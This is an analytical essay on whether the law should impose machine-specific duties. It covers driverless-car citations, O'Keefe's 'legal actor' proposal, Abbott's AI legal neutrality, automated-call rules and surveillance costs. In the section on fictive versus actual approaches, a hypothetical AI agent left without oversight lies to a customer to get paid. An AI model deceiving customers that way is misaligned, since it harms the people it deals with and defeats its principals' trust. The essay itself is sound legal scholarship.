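# Should the law impose duties on AI systems that humans doing the same act escape?

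## What it means for the law to treat a machine and a person differently

Legal systems increasingly use asymmetric rules, which attach different consequences to an act when an AI system performs it than when a person does. Many of these rules impose a machine-specific duty, which applies only when an AI system performs the act, regardless of who must fulfil the duty. For instance, a company may have to tell customers that its chatbot is a chatbot, while a human on the same support line doesn't have to disclose anything similar. Legislators are writing many such duties, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) reports nearly 100 chatbot-specific bills in US states this year. Other asymmetric rules spare a machine, or the firm behind it, something that a person would face. Scholars disagree about how far such differences make sense. The legal scholar Ryan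 Abbott defends "AI legal neutrality", the principle that the law should by default not discriminate between AI and human behaviour.

A person who makes an illegal U-turn risks a ticket, but a driverless taxi that made one in San Bruno, California, in September 2025 did not get one. Police looking for drunk drivers saw the turn, stopped the taxi and found nobody at the wheel. They reported a "glitch" to its owner, Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. A sergeant explained that officers could cite only a human driver or operator for a moving violation (Newsday, 2025).

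The rule that let the taxi go has a sensible purpose, which is to make sure the penalty falls on whoever drove and not on an owner who was somewhere else (Jalopnik, *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*). Waymo had no such exemption from parking tickets, because an officer can leave one on the vehicle. It received 8,309 of them in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, with fines of $957,008, according to city figures reported by Herger (2026) in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*. The company escaped one traffic rule and paid under another because the first applied to drivers and the second to vehicles, not because of how the cars behaved.

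California narrowed the gap between how it treats driverless cars and human drivers on 1 July 2026. Police who see a driverless car break a traffic rule may now issue a notice to its manufacturer, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). An earlier draft of the law, in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, would have required police to cite the manufacturer for the violation, much as they cite a driver. Instead, the department reviews each incident, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. A human driver who breaks the same rule still gets a ticket.

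That is less lenient than it may sound, because the regulator has powers that no traffic officer has over a motorist. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's cars from every freeway in the state. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three of them had driven into a construction closure near Burlingame, and that another incident involved highway patrol vehicles in San Francisco. One motorist's mistake does not take other motorists off the road. DeGeurin (2026), in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, writes of "two different legal realities", a fair phrase if it allows that the law is sometimes more lenient and sometimes harsher on the machine.

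### Who bears the duty

Nobody could have ticketed the taxi itself. Most legal systems divide the world into subjects, which hold rights and duties, and objects, which hold neither. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that AI systems count as objects everywhere the law has addressed the question. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that an AI system is therefore property, owes no duties and incurs no direct liability. When an object causes harm, lawyers look for a person to hold responsible, such as the maker of a product or the owner of an animal.

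A "duty on an AI system" is therefore shorthand, for now, for a duty on somebody else. That may be the developer (the firm that builds the system), the deployer (the person or firm that puts it to use) or sometimes an ordinary user. California's notices go to the manufacturer. The state's "No Robo Bosses Act" would forbid employers, as deployers, to discipline or dismiss a worker solely on the output of an automated system. The legislature passed the bill in 2026, and in mid-September it still awaited the governor's signature or veto (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*).

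Firms have tried to avoid liability by blaming their AI systems. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the case on the responsibility of deployers. Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel has proposed a law confirming that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

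Ships seem to be an exception, because maritime law allows authorities to arrest a ship and a claimant to sue the ship itself. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) uses this as a model for AI agents that have no identifiable owner. Alexander and colleagues read such cases more narrowly. A suit against a ship, or against casks of wine, lets a court bind owners who are absent or unknown, and no one supposes that the casks did wrong. They seem right about current law, though a legislature could still adapt such suits for new purposes.

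Legal rules differ in what a claimant or prosecutor must prove, as well as in who bears the duty. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, as when a driver reads a text message and hits a cyclist. Strict liability needs no proof of carelessness, so the owner of a dangerous animal may have to pay for an injury it causes, however well she guarded it. Product liability is a maker's liability for harm caused by a defect in its product. The claimant must prove the defect, but usually not carelessness. Many rules, especially in criminal law, also have a mental element, which is the intention, knowledge or recklessness required for liability. For example, a false statement that brings in money is ordinarily not fraud if the speaker honestly believed it.

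When a machine replaces a person, a different one of these concepts often applies. After a crash with a human driver, the dispute is about whether the driver took care. If the car was driving itself, the dispute may instead be about whether the car had a defect, with different evidence and a different defendant.

### Duties without rights

Some scholars want the law to put duties on the AI system itself. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this. It considers AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, and proposes that the law recognise them as "legal actors". An entity is a legal actor if the law attributes actions to the entity itself and imposes duties on it. It need not have any rights, so it need not be a legal person.

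O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving AI agents legal duties without rights. The law already separates the two, since a small child has many rights and hardly any duties. They admit that the main historical precedent for duties without rights is slavery, which they reject as a model. They propose the duties because a firm or government office that replaces an employee with an AI agent replaces someone who owes legal duties with something that owes none, though the work may be identical. Developers and principals (those on whose behalf an agent acts) would also have to ensure that their agents obey the law by design, so that an agent refuses an illegal order.

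One reply is that an AI system is a tool, and we blame the stabber, not the knife. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that if a knife could perceive that it was about to be used in a murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. This is a good argument for requiring people to build such knives, but a weaker one for placing the duty on the knife itself, since a duty on the knife-maker might achieve the same result.

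Another difficulty is the mental element, since an AI system may have no intentions in the ordinary sense. Courts already infer what people intended from outward evidence, and the proposal is that they could do the same with an AI agent's instructions, training and written reasoning. If that fails, legislators could define separate offences for AI agents, with no mental element.

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, record two opposing criticisms of the "legal actor" label. One is a recurring worry that it draws attention away from developers. The other is that duties with no rights at all would be unworkable, because a court might have to allow an agent a lawyer, an appeal and some defences to judge fairly whether it broke the law. They concede that this second criticism seems correct, which matters to anyone who fears a slide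 towards full personhood. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that full personhood for today's leading AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous.

### Two ways to say that an AI system broke the law

Unless the law changes, it is unclear what "the AI broke the law" could mean. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) compares requiring AI systems to follow the law to requiring cows to follow it, because no laws apply to either. He describes two ways to resolve this.

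Under the fictive approach, saying that an AI system broke the law is shorthand for saying that a human who did the same thing would have broken it. Under the actual approach, the law imposes duties on AI agents themselves, so an agent can break the law in the same sense that a person can. In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), a founder staffs a company with AI agents and leaves them to work without oversight. Suppose one of them lies to a customer to get paid. The agent has breached a duty of its own under the actual approach, but under the fictive approach it has only done something that would be fraud if a human had done it with the required state of mind.

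O'Keefe prefers the actual approach, at least in some cases. His strongest reason is that some of an AI agent's acts may have no human equivalent. An agent might copy itself and hand tasks to the copies, talk to hundreds of people at once, erase its own memory, or use tools that no human can operate. A judge would then have to ask whether something no human could do would have been illegal if a human had done it. In August 2025, O'Keefe allowed that existing agents still worked at roughly human pace and scale, but that is less true now. Blycha and colleagues, writing in late 2026, describe collections of agents that are beginning to operate across organisational boundaries.

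He also points to laws that would apply only to AI systems, such as a duty on agents to keep a readable log of their reasoning. No human could violate that duty, so comparing the agent with a human does not help. He is right, but a legislature can put such a duty on the developer instead, as California has done with driverless cars. His point therefore mainly helps those who already want the agent to hold the duty.

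Another reason comes from respondeat superior, the doctrine that makes employers liable for torts (civil wrongs) that employees commit in their work. Some scholars would extend it to the principals of AI agents. But the doctrine applies only if the employee committed a tort, and an agent that owes no duties cannot commit one. O'Keefe grants that lawmakers could stretch the fiction to cover this too, but objects that doing so would require an additional change in the law. The actual approach has the real but modest advantage of not needing that change.

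O'Keefe also likes the actual approach because once the law recognises an entity and imposes duties on it, lawmakers can more easily give it rights later, though they don't have to. He thinks this flexibility is useful while it is unclear whether AI systems should have rights. Anyone who shares Hoel and Aguirre's fears will see it as a drawback.

O'Keefe acknowledges that the fictive approach has several merits. It needs no new category of legal entity, and it probably matches what people mean when they say that a chatbot infringed copyright. It also follows a familiar form of legal reasoning. For example, the King of England may be immune from prosecution, but anyone can still ask whether his conduct would be unlawful without that immunity.

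Legislators also seem to find the test usable. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, included in its definition of "critical harm" certain conduct by an AI model that would be a crime if a human committed it. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues list later bills in New York and Illinois with similar wording. The comparison works well for a U-turn or a lie to one customer.

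### Four kinds of asymmetric rule

It helps to divide rules that treat machines and people differently into four kinds, based on what they change, because a good reason for one kind may not support another.

Some rules add duties when a machine replaces a person. Since July 2026, makers of driverless cars in California have had to keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and fit each car with a two-way voice link, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They must also direct their fleets to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an emergency message, according to Plural Policy. Human motorists have none of these duties, but a police officer can shout at them, so some of these duties only restore communication that is lost when a car has no driver.

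Some proposals would impose a stricter liability standard on AI developers. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would make developers of certain AI models strictly liable for certain injuries to third parties if the model did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime in an adult human of sound mind. The bill judges the model's conduct by a human standard but holds the developer liable however careful the developer was. A driving instructor, by contrast, is not strictly liable for a former pupil's careless driving.

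A withheld right is a protection that a person could invoke but that fails when a machine produces the same thing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot that allegedly caused a teenager's suicide, a court declined to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues note that the court gave serious weight to the view that protected speech has to come from a human being who chose to express something. A human author of the same words might still have lost the case, but would not have had to overcome that objection.

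Some asymmetries favour the machine, either because lawmakers deliberately grant it an immunity or because the law has a gap. A gap can open unintentionally, as it did in San Bruno, because the people who wrote the traffic rules assumed that a moving car has a driver. The Miami Herald (2026) wrote that driverless cars had "gotten away with it", unlike cars with human drivers.

### When is it the same act?

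Whether the law treats a machine and a person differently for the same act depends on how the act is described, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the description should include speed, scale, copying or purpose. For example, a student who reads a novel and a developer who trains a model on it do the same thing if both acts are described as learning from a book. The acts differ if the description includes that the developer made a complete copy of the novel, did the same with a great many other books, and did it to build a product for sale.

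Whether California's freeway ban looks excessive depends on the same choice. The three cars in the construction closure were all run by one company's driving system. If they count as three drivers who each made a mistake, the ban looks wildly excessive, because no state would clear its freeways of motorists after three of them drove past the cones. If the system counts as one driver who kept making the same mistake, the ban looks more like an ordinary suspended licence. The facts of the incident don't settle which description is right. O'Keefe raises the same problem when he notes that courts may need a doctrine for when several instances of one model count as a single actor.

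Describing an act with little detail helps people who want equal treatment, since it makes an asymmetric rule look like discrimination, while a detailed description lets the rule's defenders say that the law is merely treating different acts differently. A partial check is to ask whether a feature would matter if a person had it. A driver's tenth offence commonly brings a heavier penalty than the first, so it is fair to include the number of acts when describing what a machine did. Purpose also passes, because the law often distinguishes people who copy something for private study from people who copy it for sale, but the fact that a machine did the act does not pass by itself.

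Like O'Keefe's human-comparison test, the check fails when an AI system has features that no person has. No settled rule for humans covers someone who talks to hundreds of people at once and remembers every word, so a court or legislature facing such a case has to go back to the purpose of the existing rules.

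## The case for equal treatment and a test for exceptions

Ryan Abbott's argument for equal treatment in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020) starts with businesses that can choose between a person and a machine for the same job. Ideally, they would pick whichever does it better or more cheaply, but Abbott argues that legal rules often influence the choice. A company may replace a worker with a slightly more expensive chatbot to save payroll tax. A carmaker may hold back a driverless car that is safer than a human driver because the carmaker would face stricter liability than the driver does. A research firm may avoid using AI to invent things if it doubts that it can patent them.

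Lawmakers mostly didn't intend these effects, since they wrote the rules when only people did such work. Abbott argues that the effects also defeat the rules' own purposes. Liability for accidents exists partly to prevent them, so a liability rule that keeps a safer car off the road works against that purpose. He concludes that the law should by default hold people and AI to the same standard for the same behaviour. In The Breaker's interview *AI challenges traditional concepts of human exceptionality*, he argues that two entirely different sets of legal standards for the same sort of behaviour probably don't work well.

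Equal treatment would remove machines' legal advantages as well as their disadvantages. Abbott thinks US tax law favours machines and accident law disfavours them, so neutrality would help human workers in the first case and carmakers in the second.

The argument works best when a person and a machine are substitutes and we can measure which does better. Abbott's example is an AI system that is "significantly safer than a person", but nobody yet knows whether a new system is that safe. So a state may be sensible to demand evidence before it allows driverless cars on the road. This may still be neutral treatment, since human learners also have to pass a test.

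### Exceptions, and no rights for machines

Abbott treats neutrality as a default that lawmakers may depart from for good reasons. He says it should not come at the expense of transparency or accountability. Safety can also matter more, so it may be better to send machines to mine in hazardous conditions even if people are more efficient at it. A state might also have good grounds for leaving the decision to kill in war with people, even if an AI system picked out targets more efficiently than soldiers do. In MIT Technology Review, he put the principle more mildly, writing that the law "should tend not to discriminate" between AI and human behaviour.

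Abbott thinks AI systems lack humanlike consciousness and interests and so don't morally deserve rights, and he doesn't claim that discrimination is unfair to them. In his view, the law should treat them as if they had rights only when that benefits people. For example, it might be useful for a driverless car to hold its own insurance policy, so that injured pedestrians get paid. He compares this to corporations, which can own property and sign contracts because that makes human commerce more efficient.

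In *AI Legal Neutrality*, an extract from the book, Abbott rejects full legal personhood for AI. If AI systems could vote, anyone could try to win an election by creating more of them. He allows that legal personality for AI "could consist solely of obligations", which is close to the duties without rights that O'Keefe and colleagues propose. But he warns that even this could encourage people to humanise AI systems and expect too much of them.

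### When nobody can tell who did what

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, make a newer argument for equal treatment that doesn't depend on distorted choices. They start from the problem that people and AI systems now often work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions. In their example, an AI agent researches a topic on the web and drafts a report. The user decides the report's purpose, while the agent decides which sources to trust, how to weigh conflicting information and how to structure the result. If the user then works the draft into her own report, it becomes unclear who wrote what.

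Many legal rules assume that someone can tell which contributions came from a person and which came from an AI. Mukherjee and Chang propose that when reasonable record-keeping can't establish this, the law should treat human and AI contributions as equivalent in assigning rights and responsibility. They present this as a practical default and don't claim that people and machines are morally equal. As precedent, they cite a uniform law, adopted by most US states, that gives electronic signatures the same validity as ink ones.

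Mukherjee and Chang's argument is narrower than Abbott's, since it doesn't apply when everyone knows that a machine acted alone, as the driverless taxi in San Bruno did. They also disagree with him about what equal treatment requires. For accidents, Abbott wants to judge the AI's behaviour by the negligence standard that applies to people, while Mukherjee and Chang would replace hard questions about causation with strict liability or no-fault compensation schemes. Lawmakers can equalise two standards by raising one or lowering the other, and the principle of neutrality doesn't determine which they should do.

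### Craig's objection

Carys Craig, a copyright scholar at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto, considers neutrality an interesting idea but a potentially dangerous default. In *The Relational Robot*, Craig (2022) objects that Abbott focuses too much on the individual person or thing. He infers that the law should treat a person and a machine alike because they behave alike. Craig calls this a false equivalence because it disregards inherent differences between people and robots and the social setting in which they act. She would start from the law's goals and allocate rights and duties taking into account the relationships they shape.

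Part of the purpose of a jury is that a defendant's fellow citizens take responsibility for convicting her. A machine that heard the same evidence as a juror and reached the same verdict would have behaved as the juror did, but it can't take that responsibility, however accurate it is.

Craig, in *Technological neutrality*, defends a version of neutrality in which lawmakers recalibrate rights as circumstances change, rather than only extending existing rights to each new technology. This approach doesn't always favour people over machines. Craig (2022), in *The AI-Copyright Challenge*, uses it to conclude that AI-generated works should get no copyright, which treats a machine's output worse than a person's. But Craig also concludes that training an AI system on copyrighted works does not infringe, and so rejects a special burden on developers.

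In *Alternative Perspectives on AI Legal Neutrality*, the final chapter of his 2020 book, Abbott defends the principle as coherent even though it lets the law treat people and AI differently and will sometimes conflict with other goals. He also argues that the law should not hold back AI to protect people from competition, and that suitable legal frameworks can manage AI's dangers. He later replied to Craig and other commentators in *Rational Robots* (2022).

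In the Breaker interview, he responds to the moral argument that the law should reserve inventorship for humans to promote traditional human activities. He says that patents exist to benefit society, not inventors. He also says that existing laws have worked well for a long time and that a whole new legal system for AI could have unintended consequences.

Abbott and Craig disagree less than they seem to, because both judge a rule by its purpose. They differ about where to start and what counts as a purpose. Abbott's examples mostly concern results, such as fewer crashes or more inventions, and if a result is all we want, it is hard to see why it should matter who produced it. His answer about patents is convincing for that reason, but it doesn't carry over to juries, where the law also protects the relationship between the people involved.

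Abbott's default is still useful because it requires anyone who wants an asymmetric rule to justify it. But it provides no standard for judging which reasons are good enough.

### The law of the horse

Lawyers had a similar argument about the internet in the 1990s. Frank Easterbrook, a US federal judge, told a conference on the law of cyberspace that there was no more need for such a subject than for a "law of the horse". In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996) argued that a course on cases about people who buy horses, race them or get kicked by them would be shallow and would miss the principles that unite those cases. He thought students would do better to learn the general law of property, contracts and torts. Similarly, he thought lawmakers should develop sound general rules on intellectual property and then apply them to computer networks.

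One of his reasons was that rules tailored to a new technology would fit it badly. He thought that lawyers' predictions about new technology were very likely to be false, and that whatever he knew about cyberspace would be outdated within five years. This is a good warning for anyone drafting AI laws in 2026.

Easterbrook also argued that computers had mostly made copying, an old activity, cheaper. If cheaper copying led more people to break the law, the government might need more prosecutors, but he thought that "movement along a cost continuum" did not call for a change in the substance of the law. On this view, it shouldn't matter much that a machine can do something more cheaply than a person can.

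Lawrence Lessig, then Easterbrook's colleague at the University of Chicago, was in the audience. He replied in *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) that a general rule can depend on facts nobody thought to write into it. For example, laws against selling pornography to children work fairly well in shops because a shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child. A child could wear a disguise, but disguises are expensive and not very effective. A website in the 1990s couldn't tell a child from an adult, so the same law worked much less well online.

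Lessig's other example was shopping. If a guard wrote down your name at the door and an employee followed you around timing how long you looked at each item, you would notice and could leave. An online shop could do this without your noticing, so you would have no real chance to consent or refuse.

He thought lawmakers in such cases have to decide whether to change the rule or change the technology so that the old rule works again. He counted law as one of four constraints on behaviour, alongside social norms, markets and architecture, by which he meant the physical world or, online, the software.

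Lessig's reply matters here because many rules written for people rely on human limits. People get tired, expect to be paid and can be in only one place at a time, so lawmakers have rarely needed to limit how much one person can do. If a machine removes one of these limits, the same rule can have very different effects. Easterbrook's advice to look for general principles still holds, but preserving a principle may require changing the rule.

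### Three questions

The test proposed here, which is neither Abbott's nor Craig's, is meant to keep what is right in both positions. It builds on the ordinary legal distinction between over-inclusive rules, which catch cases outside their purpose, and under-inclusive rules, which miss cases within that purpose. A minimum voting age is both, since it excludes some thoughtful sixteen-year-olds and admits some thoughtless adults.

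A rule that applies only to machines can have the same two faults, so it makes sense to ask:

1. What is the rule for?
2. Does the machine's act differ from a person's in a property that matters to that purpose?
3. Could the rule name that property, so that people who share it are caught too?

The purpose given in answer to the first question shouldn't mention machines. Otherwise a legislature could say that a ban on AI translators is meant to prevent translation by AI, and any rule would pass the test. An acceptable purpose would be to prevent dangerous mistranslations in hospitals, because that leaves open whether machines make more of them than people do.

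The law should treat a machine's act like the same act by a person unless the two differ in a way that matters. This applies to exemptions as well as to duties. Traffic rules exist to keep roads safe, and an illegal U-turn is no safer when nobody is at the wheel, so the taxi in San Bruno should not have escaped a penalty. There may still be a good reason to penalize someone other than a driver.

If there is a relevant difference, answering the third question usually gives a reason against a machine-specific duty. Suppose a city worries that delivery robots are blocking pavements because they are wide and slow. It could limit the width and speed of anything that makes deliveries on the pavement, which would also apply to a man with an oversized handcart. This rule would be fairer to competitors and less likely to become outdated when robots get narrower.

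Craig might object that the test favours Abbott's view, since some relationships may be valuable precisely because everyone in them is human. The test can accommodate part of this objection, because a jury's purpose could be to ensure that the people who convict a defendant are answerable to the same laws and could one day stand trial themselves. But someone who thinks that human judgment matters in itself will find the first question too restrictive, and the test can't settle that disagreement.

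### Automated calls

The law has long treated automated telephone callers more strictly than human ones. With some exceptions, the US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 prohibits calling a home with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" to deliver a message unless the person called has agreed beforehand (Orrick, *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations*, 2024). A human caller reading out the same message doesn't need consent under that provision.

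The purpose of restricting automated calls is to leave people in peace, which is easy to state without mentioning machines. Congress found in *Public Law 102-243* (1991) that residential telephone subscribers considered automated calls a nuisance and an invasion of privacy, regardless of the message's content or sender.

Two decades after his lecture on horses, Easterbrook explained how an automated call differs from a human one. Indiana had banned automated calls with recorded messages unless the recipient consented, either in advance or to a live operator at the start of the call. A veterans' group that wanted to make political calls argued that the ban violated its freedom of speech. Easterbrook (2017) upheld the ban for a federal appeals court in *Patriotic Veterans, Inc. v. Zoeller*. He wrote that the lack of a live person makes a call frustrating for the recipient but cheap for the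 caller, and that the low cost multiplies the number of calls.

Two separate properties of recorded calls directly affect people's peace and quiet. A recorded message can't answer a question or adjust when it reaches someone at a funeral, which makes each call worse. The calls are also cheap, so people receive more of them. Someone who talks to each stranger for two minutes can reach at most 30 an hour, while a machine has no such limit and the caller has little reason to stop.

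Easterbrook accepted cheapness as a reason for a special rule, although he had said in 1996 that lower costs don't call for a change in legal substance. The two positions may seem inconsistent, but he was deciding only whether Indiana was entitled to pass the law, so he didn't have to think it wise. His explanation is still persuasive, and it shows how a change in cost can matter when high costs had been preventing some of the conduct that the law would otherwise have had to restrict.

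The law could regulate these properties without mentioning machines. For example, it could limit how many strangers a firm may call in a day, which would also cover a large call centre staffed by people. But a recipient couldn't tell whether a firm had exceeded the limit, because she sees only her own call. A firm could also divide its calls among several companies to stay below the limit, and an authority would need to collect and combine their records to detect this.

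The law could also forbid unwanted calls in general. The federal do-not-call registry comes close, since people can use it to refuse calls from humans as well as machines. But Easterbrook explained that many callers are exempt from it or ignore it, because checking the government's list against their own is expensive. It covers landlines, and people can now move a landline number to a mobile phone, so callers find it hard to tell which kind they are dialling. But he noted that anyone setting up an automated call "knows its own technology", so it is reasonable to keep the general rule and add a stricter one for machines.

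The stricter rule is imperfect. It doesn't cover call centers where low-paid workers read a script to strangers all day. It could also apply to callers who do little harm, such as a small club that records one message for its forty members, though Indiana exempts messages to people who have a current business or personal relationship with the caller.

AI has made it less certain that the restrictions fit the reasons for them. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telephone services, ruled that the 1991 restrictions cover voices generated by AI. But if an AI voice, unlike a recording, can answer questions and take your number off the list when you ask, the frustration that Easterbrook described is less of a reason to restrict it. The low cost of the calls is still enough to justify the rule for mass calling, but not for a plumber whose AI assistant rings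 three people a day.

### When "machine" is a good enough stand-in

Lawmakers often use something easy to observe in place of the property they care about. For example, they use age in place of maturity so that officials don't have to interview every voter. They can use "machine" in the same way when they can't practically name the property that matters, provided that the category is easy to verify, rarely wrong and hard to evade.

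Automated calls originally met the first condition easily. The caller knew whether it was using a recording, and the recipient could usually hear it. With AI voices the caller still knows, but the recipient may not. According to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024), the Commission's ruling also covers voice cloning, which can make a call seem to come from a particular real person. Honest firms can comply as easily as before, but dishonest ones are now harder to catch. Similarly, Lessig's shopkeeper could check a customer's age by looking at her, while a website could not.

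The more closely being a machine matches the property that matters, the less often the stand-in is wrong. In 1991 nearly every caller using a recording could make a great many calls cheaply, and hardly any individual human caller could. That match can become closer or looser over time. If ordinary people start using AI assistants to make a few calls a day, the rule will catch more harmless cases, and lawmakers will have better reason to replace it with a limit on the number of calls or to exempt small callers. A machine-specific duty should therefore include a review date.

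Evasion is the hardest problem, because a firm can often add a person to an automated process without changing much. For example, some call centres had a live agent listen to the conversation and choose which recorded clips to play. The FCC held that the restrictions on artificial or prerecorded voices still applied, and it confirmed this in 2024. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) notes that they apply even if a live agent controls the voice.

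This looks too broad if each agent handles one call at a time and responds to what people say, because such calls aren't especially cheap or unresponsive. But if an agent's presence were enough to escape the rule, firms could hire one person to watch over a hundred calls. Restricting some harmless calls may be justified to prevent that, especially since a firm can avoid the restriction by letting its agents do the talking themselves.

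The stand-in works much less well for the reports that Mukherjee and Chang describe. A caller knows whether it used an artificial voice, but someone who has spent a week revising a report with an AI agent may not know which of the report's judgments were her own. Even an honest author therefore couldn't say whether a rule for machine-written reports applied to hers. A regulator worried about invented sources in such reports would do better to require everyone who files a report to check its sources.

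## Scale: when a permitted act is repeated millions of times

One unwanted call is a small annoyance, and Indiana restricted recorded calls largely because a machine can make so many of them. People who defend machine-specific duties often generalise from cases like this, arguing that the law can tolerate an act from one person and still restrict a machine that repeats it a million times. But "scale" covers three effects. A machine can make an act so easy that a practical limit on it disappears, many small harms can add up to a large one, and copies of one system can make the same mistake everywhere. These effects call for different rules, and people can sometimes produce them without any AI.

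### When expense protected privacy

Police in the United States may follow a car along public roads without a warrant. They could have followed almost anyone for a month, but they seldom did because it took so many officers, an obstacle that GPS trackers removed.

In the Supreme Court's *US v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a tracker to a suspected drug dealer's Jeep without a valid warrant and recorded its movements for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and generally requires police to get a warrant, but they disagreed about why. The majority relied on the physical attachment of the tracker to the Jeep. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, thought the attachment trivial and relied on the length of the tracking. He wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither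 constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, so people could reasonably expect the police not to do it in most investigations. Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined the majority but agreed with Alito on this point. She added that cheap, secret tracking escapes the ordinary checks of limited police resources and community hostility.

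The majority pointed out an awkward consequence of Alito's view. Earlier cases suggested that officers could lawfully watch someone in public for four weeks if they had the staff, so the police might need a warrant to learn from a device what a team of detectives could learn without one. A GPS tracker is not an AI system, but this rule would be asymmetric in the same way as one that binds AI systems and not humans. Alito's reasoning offers a defence of the asymmetry. He noted that only an unusually important investigation could have justified the expense of long surveillance. The expense therefore served part of the purpose of a warrant, because the police needed a good reason before they started.

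A majority of the court adopted this reasoning in 2018, in a case about a series of robberies in and around Detroit. Police had obtained a suspect's mobile phone records under a statute that did not require a warrant, according to the UNC School of Government's *Carpenter v. United States*. The court held that obtaining seven days of phone location records was a search. People leave their cars but carry their phones nearly everywhere, and phone companies keep records on everyone, including people nobody suspects yet. Police can also use the records to trace a suspect's past movements, which an officer who starts following the suspect today cannot observe.

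The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026). Police investigating a bank robbery had asked Google which phones were within 150 metres of the bank at about the time of the crime. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine of them, and finally three names. The government argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search. The court ruled 6 to 3 that this was a search, partly because the police could pick those two hours from a database covering all of a user's movements. It left open whether the warrant was valid, as NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains.

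*Chatrie* changes the argument from scale, because the 2026 majority worried about how much the police could look up whenever they liked, while Alito in *Jones* had worried about how much they recorded. Police use of geofence warrants had also grown quickly once the technique was easy. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

### What it costs to follow someone

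Alito gave no figures for the cost of following a car, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated it in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. They estimated that an FBI agent cost $50 an hour, including benefits. Following a car secretly takes about five agents in five cars, so that one car can take over whichever way the suspect turns. With $5 an hour to run each car, the total is $275 an hour.

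A GPS tracker needs agents only to install and remove it. Bankston and Soltani allowed two agents an hour for each task, which costs $200 in total, and added a $40 monthly service fee. They also priced the radio "beepers" that police used in the 1980s, which still required two agents to follow the signal in a car.

| Method | One day | One week | 28 days | Cost per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
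| Secret pursuit with five cars | $6,600 | $46,200 | $184,800 | $275 |
| Radio beeper | $2,720 | $17,840 | $70,760 | $105.30 |
| GPS tracker | $240 | $240 | $240 | $0.36 |

Over 28 days the pursuit costs 770 times as much as the tracker. (Bankston and Soltani write "nearly 775 times", but their own totals give 770.) These rough estimates leave out the price of equipment and the time spent studying the results. Leaving out that time matters more now, because software can also do much of the studying.

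Bankston and Soltani illustrate the difference with the 3,000 trackers that the FBI was using when the court decided *Jones*. Following 3,000 people with five agents each would take 15,000 agents, and the FBI had 13,785. Even 15,000 would be enough only if agents never slept. At the 50-hour week they use to calculate pay, following that many people around the clock would take about 50,000 agents.

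"Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance" proposes a rule of thumb that using a new surveillance technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. This would explain why the Supreme Court allowed the police to follow a beeper on public roads in 1983 but later objected to GPS tracking. A beeper cuts the cost of a long pursuit by a bit more than half, while GPS costs less than a tenth as much as a beeper, even for a single day.

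One could object that this punishes the police for being efficient, which is close to Easterbrook's point about cheaper copying. Bankston and Soltani reply that they welcome better policing but not a sudden, radical increase in police power without new safeguards. That seems right, though they admit that their tenfold line is somewhat arbitrary. It also misses cumulative drops in cost, because they compare each technique with the previous generation of technology. Two successive generations that each cut costs by a factor of five would both pass, although together they would make surveillance 25 times cheaper.

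Still, unlike a ban on particular devices, their rule could apply to techniques that nobody has invented yet, because it is based on the property that matters, a collapse in cost.

### Live facial recognition

The European Union has taken the other approach and regulates the technology by name. Live facial recognition compares the face of everyone who passes a camera with a list of people the police are looking for. An officer with a good memory can do the same using a few photographs, and doesn't need a judge's permission to look at a crowd. London's Metropolitan Police has used "super-recognisers", officers who are unusually good at remembering faces.

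The EU's AI Act prohibits the police from using live facial recognition in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. They may use it to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, such as abduction; to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, imminent threat to life; and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A member state must first pass a law allowing such uses, and the police normally need advance approval from a court or an independent authority.

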